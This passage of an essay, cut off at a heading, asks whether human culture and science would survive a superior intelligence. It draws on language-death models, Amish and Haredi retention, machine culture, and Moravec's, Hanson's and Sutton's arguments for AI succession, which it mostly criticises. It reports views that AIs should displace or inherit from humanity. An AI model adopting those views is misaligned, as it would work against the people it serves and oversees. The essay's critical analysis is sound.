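(x/(1 − x))^(a − 1) = (1 − s)/s

With a at 1.31 and s at 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.5. Raising that to the power 1/0.31 gives about 3.7, so X needs about 3.7 speakers for every speaker of Y. A language with this modest disadvantage in status therefore survives only if at least about 79% of the population already speak it. Even if 60% speak it, it loses about 132 speakers for every 100 it gains.

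The threshold falls steeply as a language's status rises. A language with a status of 0.3 needs about 94% of the population to survive, one at 0.5 needs half, and one at 0.7 needs 6%. In the examples Abrams and Strogatz plot, the declining language has a fitted status between 0.26 and 0.46.

This gives Chiang's editor some comfort if metahumans are rare, because a human culture of low status could still be safely above its threshold. But if the newcomers were machines, they could become the majority by running more copies, without converting anybody, and people would then switch towards the majority's culture.

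I would not put much weight on the exact figures. The model leaves out geography, social class and changes in status over time. It also has four adjustable numbers for each region, and some regions supplied only a single census, broken down by age, so a good fit isn't strong evidence. *Principles of parametric estimation in modeling* raises the question of what the status parameter means and how anyone could estimate it. Abrams and Strogatz infer it from the decline it is supposed to explain. If the exponent were below 1, the smaller language would gain more than its share of switchers and both languages would survive, and the average exponent is only a little over one standard deviation from 1.

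The model does capture how a weaker language can die without anyone wanting it to. In Huánuco, Peru, the low status of Quechua has driven such a rapid shift to Spanish that some children can't talk to their grandparents. A similar loss deters parents in Chiang's story, but in Huánuco it skips a generation, because the parents can talk to both the children and the grandparents.

### How two languages can persist

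The model has no bilingual speakers, so it leaves out those parents. Adding bilingual speakers does not by itself save the weaker language. If households are bilingual only while they switch from one language to the other, one language still dies out, though in a different way.

The outcome can change if bilinguals have a reason to keep both languages. Parents might speak English at work but want Gaelic at home or in church, and this separate demand can offset the losses elsewhere. Similarity between the languages also helps. Galician and Spanish speakers learn each other's language easily, so a large bilingual group can keep both alive. *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence* (2024) shows another way both can survive. If people don't learn a language until enough of those around them speak it, the pull of the larger language is limited, and each language can settle at a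 steady share of speakers.

This suggests that the half-upgraded scientists would need not only to follow both sides but also to prefer doing some things the human way, such as teaching their children or arguing with old friends. The similarity condition is less encouraging, since DNT and human language are extremely different.

Abrams and Strogatz's own explanation for bilingual societies is that the two groups mostly lived apart until recently, so the competition has only just begun. They add that policy, education and advertising can slow a language's decline by raising its status, as they did for French in Quebec. In their equation, a language that 10% of people speak would need a status of about 0.66, roughly twice that of its rival, to avoid declining. Few minorities can gain that much status in the eyes of the majority. It may be easier for a minority to keep the majority at a distance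 and develop its own measures of status.

### How the Amish and the Haredim keep their children

The Amish, a Christian group in North America with roots in the Reformation, have done this for more than a century. They numbered about 5,000 in 1920, according to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts them at 421,200, up 32% since 2017, and says that the population doubles about every 20 years. (The growth since 2017 works out at a doubling every 22.)

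Hardly any of the Amish population's growth comes from converts. In an interview with Penn State, Anderson said that he and his colleagues found only 154 people who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years. Amish America's *Study* points out that the data mainly cover 2002 to 2011, but even several times as many converts would add little to a population of this size. The Amish grow because they have five or more children on average and because at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. Retention may have been lower in the past. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We’re All Amish?* (2018) cites a figure from the literature of about a quarter leaving.

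In Chiang's story the parents make the final choice, but Amish children make it themselves, in their late teens or early twenties. Amish children's choice depends heavily on how strict their church is. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6% of children from the more traditional families leave, compared with about half from the most progressive ones. The researcher Kraybill explains that progressive families already live much like neighbouring groups that permit cars, so their children have a "shorter leap" to make.

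Birth rates vary much less than retention. *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* finds 5.76 births per woman in the progressive New Order churches and 6.09 in the Old Order. Ignoring early deaths, the New Order gains 1.4 new members for each parent, because half the children leave. The Old Order loses only 6% and gains 2.9. Nearly all the difference comes from retention. *Amish Population Pyramids* (2022), based on a 2010 church directory, also finds that the stricter groups in Holmes County grow faster than the New Order.

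This is the best evidence I know of for the editor's claim about incentives. People are more likely to leave when they can do it in small steps than when it takes one large leap. The evidence is imperfect because families who are already drifting away may choose a progressive church, and members of strict churches tend to live in more secluded places. But choosing a progressive church is also a way of leaving gradually, and living in seclusion makes gradual leaving harder.

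The Amish control the size of the leap partly by restricting which technology they use. *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes them as avoiding technology that leads members to mix with outsiders, either by using it or by training to maintain it. This covers cars, telephones, the internet and outside schools. An Amish family may still accept a lift in a neighbour's car, but owning one would make it easy to work and make friends thirty miles away.

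The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, live mostly in cities, so they keep themselves apart through schools, dress, dietary law and often the Yiddish language rather than distance. Many carry phones whose internet access their rabbis have restricted. Both groups demand a lot of their members and are hard to leave. A young person who has had little secular schooling, and whose relatives and friends all belong, gives up a great deal by leaving and has few qualifications for life outside. This keeps some people in who would rather leave, which is a serious objection to copying the method.

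Times and Seasons' *Amish and Haredi Family Sizes* (2025) suggests that speakers of Yiddish and Pennsylvania Dutch might form stronger communities if they also included less religious people. The strictest members would still have large families, and those who wanted fewer rules could stay nearby and keep the language. Something like this happens informally, since Penn State's Anderson says that people who leave the Amish tend to remain close to them.

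Human scientists could hardly use the Amish method in any case. In Chiang's story, they interpret metahuman work, which they couldn't do without contact with metahumans. They would have to return to their own research and rediscover what others already know.

### Hanson's forecast of an insular future

In *Four Culture Fixes*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the population of the dominant world culture to decline and "fertile insular religious subcultures like the Amish and Haredim" to replace it, unless human-level AI arrives soon. Fertility has been falling for about 250 years, and he sees little chance that governments will reverse the decline, because most people treasure the changes behind it.

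*Bow To Our Future Overlords* argues that discussions of fertility miss the importance of insularity. A pro-birth policy fails if people keep copying the norms of a world culture that rewards careers more than parenthood. Even whole nations, with their own languages and governments, have not been insular enough to resist that culture. The paper also argues that innovation will slow as the population shrinks and ages, so refusing modern technology will put the Amish at much less of a disadvantage than it does now.

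The heirs might well discard science. Hanson lists open inquiry among the things that could disappear, at least for a while, along with democracy, gender equality, legal due process and modern artistic genres. He compares the heirs to medieval monks, who decided which Roman texts to copy. He advises finding out what the heirs would value on their own terms and making it simple, cheap and easy to try in small pieces. He thinks hiding modern values in it would be a mistake.

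The easiest objection, from a reader of Overcoming Bias, is that there are fewer than 3 million Amish and Haredim in the world, and doubling every 20 years would bring them to only about 100 million in a century, or 1 to 1.5% of humanity. This is right, but it doesn't refute a forecast about several centuries, because another century of doubling would bring them to about 3 billion.

We can be much less certain that the doubling could last that long. Another reader points out that 300 million Amish could not live in small farming communities in the United States. They would have to move to cities, where they would meet mainstream culture, or have fewer children. But a third argues that isolation gets easier as a group grows, because a smaller proportion of its members live at its edge. That seems right for friendships and marriages, but a group that made up most of the economy would also have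 to run power stations and hospitals and train people to work in them.

Hanson's historical parallel, the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire, gives him little support either. A reader objects that Christianity grew mostly through conversion, whereas the Amish make almost no converts. Jabberwocking's *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* bluntly attributes the groups' success to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is the cause, the growth depends on women continuing to accept those conditions. Hanson himself, in the earlier post *The Insular Fertile Future*, doubted whether subcultures that lose a big fraction of their young people could keep growing.

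His own exception for AI matters more here. The forecast assumes that no superior intelligence appears, so it can't show that insular groups would survive one. Their success in resisting the present mainstream may not carry over, since they developed within a society that mostly tolerates them.

In another post, *Cultural Rationality*, he argues that assimilation is rarely all or nothing, because people who join another culture keep something of their own. When resistance is hopeless, merging part of a culture into a stronger one may be the best way to save that part. The editor treats assimilation simply as a danger. But for a human scientist offered a gradual therapy, it might be the only way to influence metahuman science, even though the human journals would lose another reader.

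### Culture made by machines

Instead of joining a stronger culture, people can stay in their own while something else takes over making it. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, defines its title as "culture mediated or generated by machines". The paper starts from the idea that culture evolves by variation, transmission and selection. New songs, recipes or theories appear, people pass them on, and some spread more than others. Machines now take part in all three processes.

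Their clearest example of variation is the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move it chose for move 37 of the second game. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and played better still. The quality of professional players' decisions, as rated by a similar program, hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly. Players also began to make moves that differed from both earlier human play and AlphaGo's new moves, so they were not merely copying the program.

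The editor in Chiang's story could cite Go as an example. Human players got new ideas from stronger programs and went on to develop their own. But a Go player can see every move a program makes and try it the same day, whereas the metahuman science in the story reaches humans through translations that hardly anyone can follow.

Chatbots affect transmission because people ask them questions that they might once have put to a teacher or a book. Recommendation systems affect selection by choosing which songs, articles and people a user comes across. Brinkmann and colleagues offer tentative conjectures about where this leads, and several allow for opposite outcomes. Machines might help people take part in creative work or displace them from it. They might preserve documented knowledge more faithfully, or degrade it by repeating the same biases. In one conjecture, machines learn mostly from one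 another's output, and selection among machine-made works becomes the main force in cultural evolution.

Jan Kulveit thinks this last possibility would remove a protection that people have never noticed. His essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* begins in southern Africa in 1856, when a young Xhosa woman, Nongqawuse, had a vision that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The belief died out because it ruined the community that held it.

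Kulveit compares ideas to viruses. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly has trouble spreading, which limits how deadly it can be. That limit doesn't apply in a species the virus infects only occasionally, because the virus can survive without that species. Ideas have always needed human brains, so an idea that destroyed the people who held it died out with them. If ideas come to spread mainly between AIs, they could thrive no matter how much they harm humans.

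His harmless early example is from 2024, when Google's AI advised people to add glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and soon AIs were citing the article as a source for a recipe that human cooks would never have settled on. He expects the serious cases to be less direct than the Xhosa one, with ideas persuading people to spend their money and effort on spreading them through AI. When a commenter asked for examples, he mentioned the beliefs that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs and that people ought to "merge" with them.

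A commenter on Kulveit's essay objects that between 9.2 and 9.6 million Xhosa are still there, and that the argument proves too much, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa brains either but haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa. Another reader is more precise, I think, in saying that when an idea doesn't depend on a group, evolution doesn't favor versions that spare the group or versions that harm it. Kulveit's argument shows that one safeguard could fail. For disaster to follow, harmful ideas would also need some advantage over harmless ones, such as control of human money or land. They would have one if the AIs that spread them were short of resources, as in Bostrom's competitive world.

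A further objection is that people already waste their resources in many ways, and that some waste brought on by AI would not be a catastrophe. This seems fair for a person who squanders an inheritance, but it is weaker for a culture, because a generation that stops teaching its children can't make up for it later by spending more wisely.

### Memetic capture

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) defines memetic capture as a process in which AI displaces the ways communities produce, choose, pass on and argue about their culture, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can't recognise what has happened. Sahoo describes three mechanisms. AI-made works can crowd out human ones because they are cheaper and better suited to each customer. Recommendation systems can take over the choice of what spreads. And people may work out what they value with AI companions, mentors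 and debating partners instead of with other people. Sahoo considers the third mechanism the deepest.

Sahoo argues that cultural loss is hard to notice, because culture shapes the preferences that people would use to judge it. People do notice when they lose a job or when their votes stop counting. Older cases of assimilation suggest that the argument is plausible. A child whose family once spoke Quechua, but who grew up speaking only Spanish, may feel no loss on hearing Quechua.

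The claim is also hard to test, because complaints about AI culture would show that capture isn't complete, while contentment could mean either that people have been captured or that they like what they have. Sahoo gives no data, but proposes an index that would avoid part of this problem. It is a weighted average of four measures: the share of widely consumed works that humans mainly create, the share of distribution decisions that humans make, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Most of this could in principle be measured without asking people how they feel, but the index wouldn't show how low a score is too low.

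All this shows that the editor thinks of assimilation too narrowly, as becoming a metahuman. The human scientists in the story still have human minds, but metahumans already set nearly their whole agenda.

### Changes in speech and writing since ChatGPT

Researchers have begun to measure this influence on ordinary language. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues searched about 740,000 hours of speech from 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 conversational podcast episodes. They looked for words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, such as "delve", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous". The use of these words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A lecturer might be reading from a script that ChatGPT had edited, but few people script a conversation, so the podcasts make it more likely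 that speakers had picked up the words themselves.

The change in vocabulary is real but small. English speakers adopted thousands of French words and kept speaking English. Fashions in vocabulary also pass, and this one could reverse if people came to associate "delve" with letting a machine write for them.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write stories of about eight sentences. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from a language model, and others could get up to five. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories. Those written with AI ideas scored higher for creativity, especially when the writer was less creative, but they resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone. Using the model helped individual writers, so none had a reason to stop, even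 though the collection as a whole became less varied. Parents can abandon a language in the same way, even when all of them would be sorry to lose it.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, comes closest to a study of assimilation between cultures. They gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own culture, with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians and moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. Here the AI model transmitted a stronger human culture, which for many people in the next few years may be a more realistic danger than a culture invented by machines.

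Neither experiment tracked its participants afterward. A person who accepts a suggestion in a test may write as before the next day, and Doshi and Hauser's writers might have produced more varied stories with a different model or a better prompt. The speech data cover a longer period, but they come from adults who learned to talk long before chatbots existed. Abrams and Strogatz could study language death because censuses had recorded several generations of speakers. Comparable evidence on AI would have to come from children who grow up talking to it, and in 2026 children born the month ChatGPT was released are not yet four.

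## Whether a culture survives in its successors

Some writers on AI expect human culture to outlive human beings, or at least human control of it, because machines will carry it on. If they are right, Chiang's editor could be wrong about extinction and still be right that human culture will survive.

### Moravec's heirs

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known case that human culture can survive in machines. He wrote that culture still depended on human beings, but that machines did more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture can pass from one generation of them to the next without human biology. He bluntly described a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

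Moravec (1991) bases his optimism in *The Universal Robot* on the idea that people have two kinds of heredity, one in DNA and one that passes from mind to mind by example, language and books. He says the cultural kind already contains far more information. He calls machines "the children of our minds" because they are learning human skills and taking on human goals and values.

Moravec predicts that machines will become able to run a culture without people. To conclude that this would be good, he also needs the premise that culture is the part of us that matters. The fact that culture contains more information than our genes is poor support for that premise. A phone full of videos holds more information than a human genome, which takes up less than a gigabyte, but nobody would save the phone before a child. Moravec adds that our biological heritage will at least be safe in libraries. Storage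 in a library is the lowest of the five grades of survival, and he would surely not accept it for culture.

The 1991 essay also describes a future like the one in Chiang's story, which came nine years later. In Moravec's version, humans live on Earth as if on a nature preserve, while their artificial offspring try to explain spectacular discoveries to them in baby talk. Chiang's editor would have people stay and interpret such discoveries, but Moravec would have them leave by letting a robot surgeon replace the brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. The patient can then think ten thousand times faster, and old friends soon complain that their friend has become more like the machines.

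Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, is more specific about what the machines would keep. He imagines fully automated companies with corporate law and human rights built into their motives. Human voters control the companies' taxes. Some companies set up research divisions in space, and when a parent company fails, its division is left without customers or voters. The built-in laws then matter less and less as the machines alter themselves. Each machine might keep a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changes, but Moravec expects even these to evolve by natural selection. He still thinks the machines will remain decent, because a good reputation is valuable to anyone who lives forever among others with long memories.

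This is a reasonable argument for decency, but it doesn't show that anything human survives. Immortal traders who had never heard of humans would have the same reason to keep their promises. In this future, much as in Bostrom's competitive world, human values last only as far as they give a competitive advantage, and Moravec doesn't explain how art such as string quartets would give one.

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Platt pressed Moravec on what would happen when the machines in space turned their attention to Earth. Moravec didn't expect humanity to last long, but he refused to call this a demise. He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. But parents accept that their children will replace them partly because they are going to die anyway, and the children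 are not the cause. Parents also have many years to teach and correct a child, whereas Moravec expected the machine takeover to be "swift and painless".

### Hanson's descendants

Robin Hanson borrows Moravec's phrase in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), but argues from evolution. He uses "genes" for whatever parts of a person code for the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs a tendency to value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and inquiry, and those AIs will pass it on to the AIs they help build. Hanson therefore considers AIs literally our descendants. Since natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even strange ones, he concludes that fighting AIs would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

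The last step is the only one that is a judgment, and it is the weakest step. Natural selection explains why people have the instincts they have, but it doesn't give them a reason to do what would spread their genes. For example, many people use contraception and don't think they have made a mistake.

Hanson defends his use of the word "descendant" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He counts any later thing as a descendant if an earlier one caused it and passed on its tendency to cause similar things. He accepts that the pebbles a kicked pebble knocks along are therefore descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with the kicker and soon stop moving. He says the descendants most worth indulging inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to other descendants, and are likely to spread widely.

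He thinks advanced AIs do well by these standards. They inherit a great deal and may well spread. But a superior intelligence would need our support less than a human child does, and if it displaced humans, it would greatly harm our other descendants.

A reader of the post objects that Hanson never says why anyone should care about AI descendants, since instinct and tradition taught people to care about human ones. The objection is fair, but people do care about descendants who share none of their DNA. A childless violin teacher, for example, may badly want her pupils to carry on her way of playing.

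Hanson can make a better case by comparing human heirs with AI ones. He forecasts that insular religious groups will inherit the Earth, and they may discard open inquiry and democracy. AIs that had learned from the whole written record might keep both. If so, anyone who still prefers the human heirs must care about something besides how much of modern culture survives.

He also argues that it makes sense to be wary only of rivals who already exist. It would be odd for people on Earth to take sides against their descendants in space before anyone lives there, and he thinks it is just as odd to take sides against future AIs. But many children alive today may still be living when those AIs arrive, and to them the AIs would be rivals.

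### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, keeps the prediction further apart from the judgment. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four premises for the prediction:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how the world should be run.
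2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable.

The first premise gives the argument too little support. Countries can agree not to build something without agreeing on how to run the world, although such an agreement would have to last indefinitely to refute a claim about what happens eventually. The fourth premise fits the relation between humans and other animals but fits human politics badly, since the cleverest people seldom run governments. The conclusion also covers two futures that differ greatly for culture, because an augmented human might have had a human childhood, with parents and a native language, while an AI would not.

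Sutton thinks people should be proud to design new minds, because it would mean they had succeeded in understanding their own after thousands of years of trying. He says it is our choice whether to regard AIs as our offspring. But making that choice wouldn't pass any of our culture on to them, so it can't be evidence that human culture has survived in them.

Sutton's technical views also suggest that AIs are less likely to inherit human culture. Today's language models pick up many human habits that nobody chose to give them, because they learn from human writing. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton expects future systems to learn from their own experience instead, which he thinks will be much more powerful. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way and took little from the human tradition beyond the rules. Hanson's argument depends on AIs continuing to learn from us.

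According to the same abstract, if AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, we should embrace it with courage and pride. This conflates a prediction with a value judgment. Inevitability is a good reason to prepare for something, as people do for floods, but it is not a reason to be proud of it.

Patel accepts the four premises but, unlike Sutton, takes no comfort in our kinship with AIs. He points out that the Nazis were human too, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He would treat AIs as children who need good values before they come to power. Sutton replies that humanity's record is poor, that most people have little influence over the world, and that being here first doesn't entitle us to control the future. He also suggests that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession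 is inevitable, because people who didn't want it would have no way to refuse it. Sutton could reply that they would still control their own families and local affairs, but the successors would decide how long that lasted.

### Four hard cases

These arguments rely on different relations between a culture and its successor. Hanson relies mostly on causal descent, Moravec adds resemblance and shared values, and neither requires people to keep taking part. In the following cases, some of these relations hold without the others.

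| Case | Causal descent | Resemblance | Shared values | People take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An archive that nobody reads | Yes | Complete | Nobody left to hold them | No |
| A machine that performs human music for no listener | Yes | Close | Only if the machine cares how it plays | No |
| Descendants who keep the knowledge and drop the values | Yes | Partial | No | Possibly |
| Ordinary cultural change over a thousand years | Yes | Slight | Some | Yes |

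The archive, like the library after Gowers's pandemic, shows that descent and resemblance are not enough for a culture to survive. Moravec imagines a more ambitious archive. He told Platt that machines could one day re-create human civilisation in a simulation, down to the atom. If the simulated people could think and feel, they would be part of a living culture, but the machines would control it completely. Moravec jokes that the machines could save space by leaving out whatever isn't important, and they would decide what that was.

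The second case is troubling because the machines may not value the music, rather than because they have no audience. A pianist who practises alone has no audience either, but she hears a wrong note and plays the passage again. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing describes what she has and a music box lacks. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that to value something is normally to believe that it is valuable, to feel emotions about it, to regard those emotions as deserved, and to treat it as a source of reasons for action. If machines could do all this, and also taught one another and quarrelled about tempo, they would have a living musical practice that began with humans. Nobody knows whether machines can have these emotions, but if they can, the second case is not an argument against machine heirs.

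The third case is harder for defenders of succession to answer. We still divide the hour into sixty minutes because the Babylonians counted in sixties, but nobody thinks Babylonian culture survives because of that. A machine that kept all of human medicine but didn't care whether patients recovered would be our heir in much the same way. Human descendants could also keep our medicine without caring about patients, which is why Patel's remark about the Nazis is a good one.

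The best argument that a culture can survive in its successors is that cultures have already survived great change. An English villager of 1026 could not understand modern English and would be appalled at how few people go to church, yet we say that English culture has changed, not that it has died. If it survived that, it seems arbitrary to say that our culture would die if machines changed it as much. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, describes Hanson's attempt to treat the fear of AI as part of a wider fear of changing values and of the future.

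A chain of people connects us to the villager, and each of them learned from others they could talk to and argue with. At 25 years to a generation, there have been 40 handovers since 1026. If each generation kept 97% of what it received (an invented figure), about 30% would be left. Machines that redesigned themselves every month would get through 40 handovers in three years and four months. They might lose much less, because machines can copy more exactly than teachers can. But if they changed at this pace, people could not follow the argument closely enough to take part in it.

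This suggests that successors continue a culture if they learned it from earlier practitioners, share enough standards with them at each handover that the two sides can argue about what should change, and care how the practice goes. Causal descent is necessary but counts for very little by itself, as Hanson's pebbles show. Resemblance matters only between neighbouring generations. None of this requires a biological body, so Moravec could be right that human culture might carry on in machines. For that to happen, the machines would have to learn it slowly enough, and in close enough company with people, for the first handovers to work.

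### Why later people matter

Even if a culture can continue without people, those alive now may want people to continue it. In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler asks how we would live if we knew that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after our own deaths. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after we die. He thinks few of us would be indifferent because we would already be dead, and few would add up the suffering and happiness the asteroid would prevent before deciding whether to mind.

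He then asks which projects would still seem worth doing. A project is especially vulnerable if its success may be far off, or if its value comes from benefiting many people over a long time. Cancer research is vulnerable on both counts, and much of science is vulnerable on at least one.

The asteroid also kills people we love, so it is hard to tell how much of our dismay is about anything else. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people stop having children but nobody dies early. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), people in the novel lose interest even in food, sex and art. Scheffler takes this to support what Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, calls the "afterlife conjecture", the idea that many of our values and practices rest on the assumption that humanity will go on. He also thinks we value traditions partly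 because they make us custodians of something for those who come after.

Suppose people stopped having children but machines learned everything we could teach them. Scheffler's two kinds of vulnerability would then have different results. A mathematician working on a problem that might take 300 years could hope that a machine would finish it. A cancer researcher would not have that consolation, because a cure that took 300 years would come long after the last patient had died. A composer might be somewhere in between, depending on whether the machines really listened to the music.

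Defenders of succession have two good replies. First, nobody takes over in either of Scheffler's scenarios, so the dismay may come from the thought that nobody, human or otherwise, will carry on our projects. Moravec could accept nearly everything Scheffler says and propose that machines carry them on. Second, attitudes differ, and Scheffler says he is describing his own attitudes and those of people who share them. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner whose host, according to one guest, was delighted that his generation would be the last to need to think about biological reproduction.

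Neither reply addresses another of Scheffler's observations, that valuing something is almost conceptually connected to wanting it preserved. Moravec asked Platt whether anyone really wanted thousands of years more of "the same old human soap opera", and promised more interesting stories. But for someone who loves the old stories, better ones would not replace them, just as parents would not exchange their daughter for a cleverer girl.

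### The Crow after the buffalo

The Crow, a Native American people of what is now Montana and Wyoming, lost much of their way of life even though they had human descendants. In the late nineteenth century the buffalo disappeared, the US government banned war between tribes, and the Crow moved onto a reservation under pressure. The Christian Century's *Radical Hope* recounts that their chief, Plenty Coups, talked freely about his earlier life to the writer Frank Linderman in 1927 but said nothing about the years after the mid-1880s. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened."

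The philosopher Jonathan Lear built his 2006 book *Radical Hope* around that sentence. A Crow warrior had won honour by "counting coups", or performing acts of bravery such as touching an armed enemy in battle. After the ban, a Crow could still be brave, but nothing he did could count as a coup, so he had no way to succeed at the life he had prepared for. *Comments on Jonathan Lear’s Radical Hope* contrasts this with ordinary defeat. Athens lost its democracy to Sparta, and the Confederacy lost cherished customs, but each could rebuild a working society without losing all sense of what its actions meant.

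In an interview with Shanahan in *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says he doesn't know what Plenty Coups meant, and that he was asking what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was saying something true. Lear's book is therefore weak evidence about how the Crow felt in 1890, but it shows that a people can survive after the acts that made a life successful have become impossible.

Scientists in Chiang's story are in a similar position. They can still be clever and careful, but nothing they do counts as discovering something first, and the editor's report of 25 years without original research sounds rather like "nothing happened". The editor hopes that interpretation will count instead. Lear calls Plenty Coups's hope radical because he refused to despair even though he could no longer say what he hoped for.

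Charles Taylor, reviewing Lear's book in The New York Review of Books, says many Crow survived but their culture is gone. Shanahan's interview suggests this is too strong. The Crow have a college that teaches their own history, and when Lear went to speak there, the elders wanted him, as a Jew, to give them practical advice on how a tribe survives. Years later the Field Museum in Chicago held its first exhibition by a Crow curator, Nina Sanders, who had struggled for a year over how to present it. At the ceremony afterwards, a tribal leader told her she had counted coups that day. Lear says Plenty Coups could never have imagined the phrase being used this way.

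Defenders of succession could take this as encouragement. If a Crow warrior would not have recognised his own values in an exhibition, our failure to recognise ours in how machines behave doesn't prove that those values are gone. But the phrase could take on its new meaning because a Crow leader applied it to a Crow curator, with seventy Crow guests in town for the celebration. The museum's staff could not have awarded the honour, even with complete records. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's suggestion that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools. Machines might earn a standing similar to the curator's if people came to accept them as members of their communities, but this would have to happen while there were still people to accept them.

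## What keeps a scientific tradition alive, and why keep it

The Crow could give an old honour a new meaning because living Crow still knew what it had meant. A scientific tradition, the practice of inquiry that researchers pass down through generations, also needs living people who will spend years in training. They may not want to if something else does science better. Chiang's editor calls this tradition a vital part of human culture, but says little about how it survives or what people would miss without it.

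### What scientists learn from one another

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that scientists know more than they can write down. In Hungary, he had watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs fail for a year while an identical one worked well in Germany. The Hungarians lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgment that people cannot fully put into words and that others learn by working with them. An apprentice who watches a master can pick up rules that the master doesn't know he is following. Polanyi concluded that an art dies out if nobody practises it for a generation.

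The sociologist Harry Collins found good evidence for this in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None built a working one from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had one.

People can teach skills they cannot put into words, and *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge* (2022) models how this might happen. If students copy a practice one part at a time, most end up close to the teacher but get about a sixth of the parts wrong, and only about 0.1% get everything right. But the parts of a real practice often constrain one another, so a student who gets a few right tends to find the rest. Then many students match the teacher exactly, while a few end up doing something quite different. Most of these fail, but occasionally one finds a new practice that works and that others can learn.

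Scientists also pass on standards of conduct. The American sociologist Robert Merton described four in 1942. Scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it (universalism), share what they find (communism), keep personal gain out of what they report (disinterestedness), and check claims before accepting them (organised scepticism). Scientists break all four, but they usually know when they do, and their colleagues disapprove. Chiang's metahumans broke the standard of sharing with respect to humans when they began to publish only through DNT.

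The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre opens *After Virtue* (1981) with an imagined catastrophe similar to Gowers's pandemic. The public blames scientists for a series of disasters, burns the laboratories and kills the physicists. Generations later, people try to revive science from charred pages. Children recite what is left of the periodic table and adults argue about relativity, but nobody knows how scientists used any of it.

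MacIntyre's own account of a practice helps to explain what these people lack. He imagines a child who plays chess only because an adult gives him sweets for each win. The child has every reason to cheat until he comes to value a clever plan or a hard-fought game for its own sake. Sweets, money and fame are external goods, which people can get in many ways. The goods internal to chess come only from playing it, and only people who have learned to play can judge them.

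A superior intelligence would first threaten the external goods of science. It would beat human scientists to discoveries and perhaps make their salaries hard to justify. Physicists could still enjoy seeing why a method works, but newcomers may need external rewards to get started, like the child in MacIntyre's example who first played chess for sweets. MacIntyre also thought that no practice lasts long without institutions, and institutions depend on money and status.

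### Whether a culture needs science

Human culture as a whole would survive without modern science, and even now only about one person in a thousand does research for a living.

A better defence of the editor's claim is that science trains a whole society to check what it believes. Other institutions do this too. Courts questioned witnesses and merchants audited accounts long before there were laboratories. But science is unusual in testing beliefs that nobody disputes. European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, and because patients and doctors mostly agreed that it helped, no court or auditor would have had a reason to check. In the 1830s the French doctor Pierre Louis counted how many patients recovered and found that bleeding did them little good.

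A superior intelligence might have caught the mistake centuries earlier, so it doesn't follow that people must do the checking. It matters more how far a society already depends on knowledge that ordinary experience can't test. Farmers without science could see for themselves whether a seed grew, but a country that depends on vaccines, power grids and engineered crops can't correct its errors that way. Science can therefore be vital to the cultures that now rely on it, even if human culture in general doesn't need it, as long as people rather than machines are responsible for noticing when something has gone wrong.

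### How many learners a skill needs

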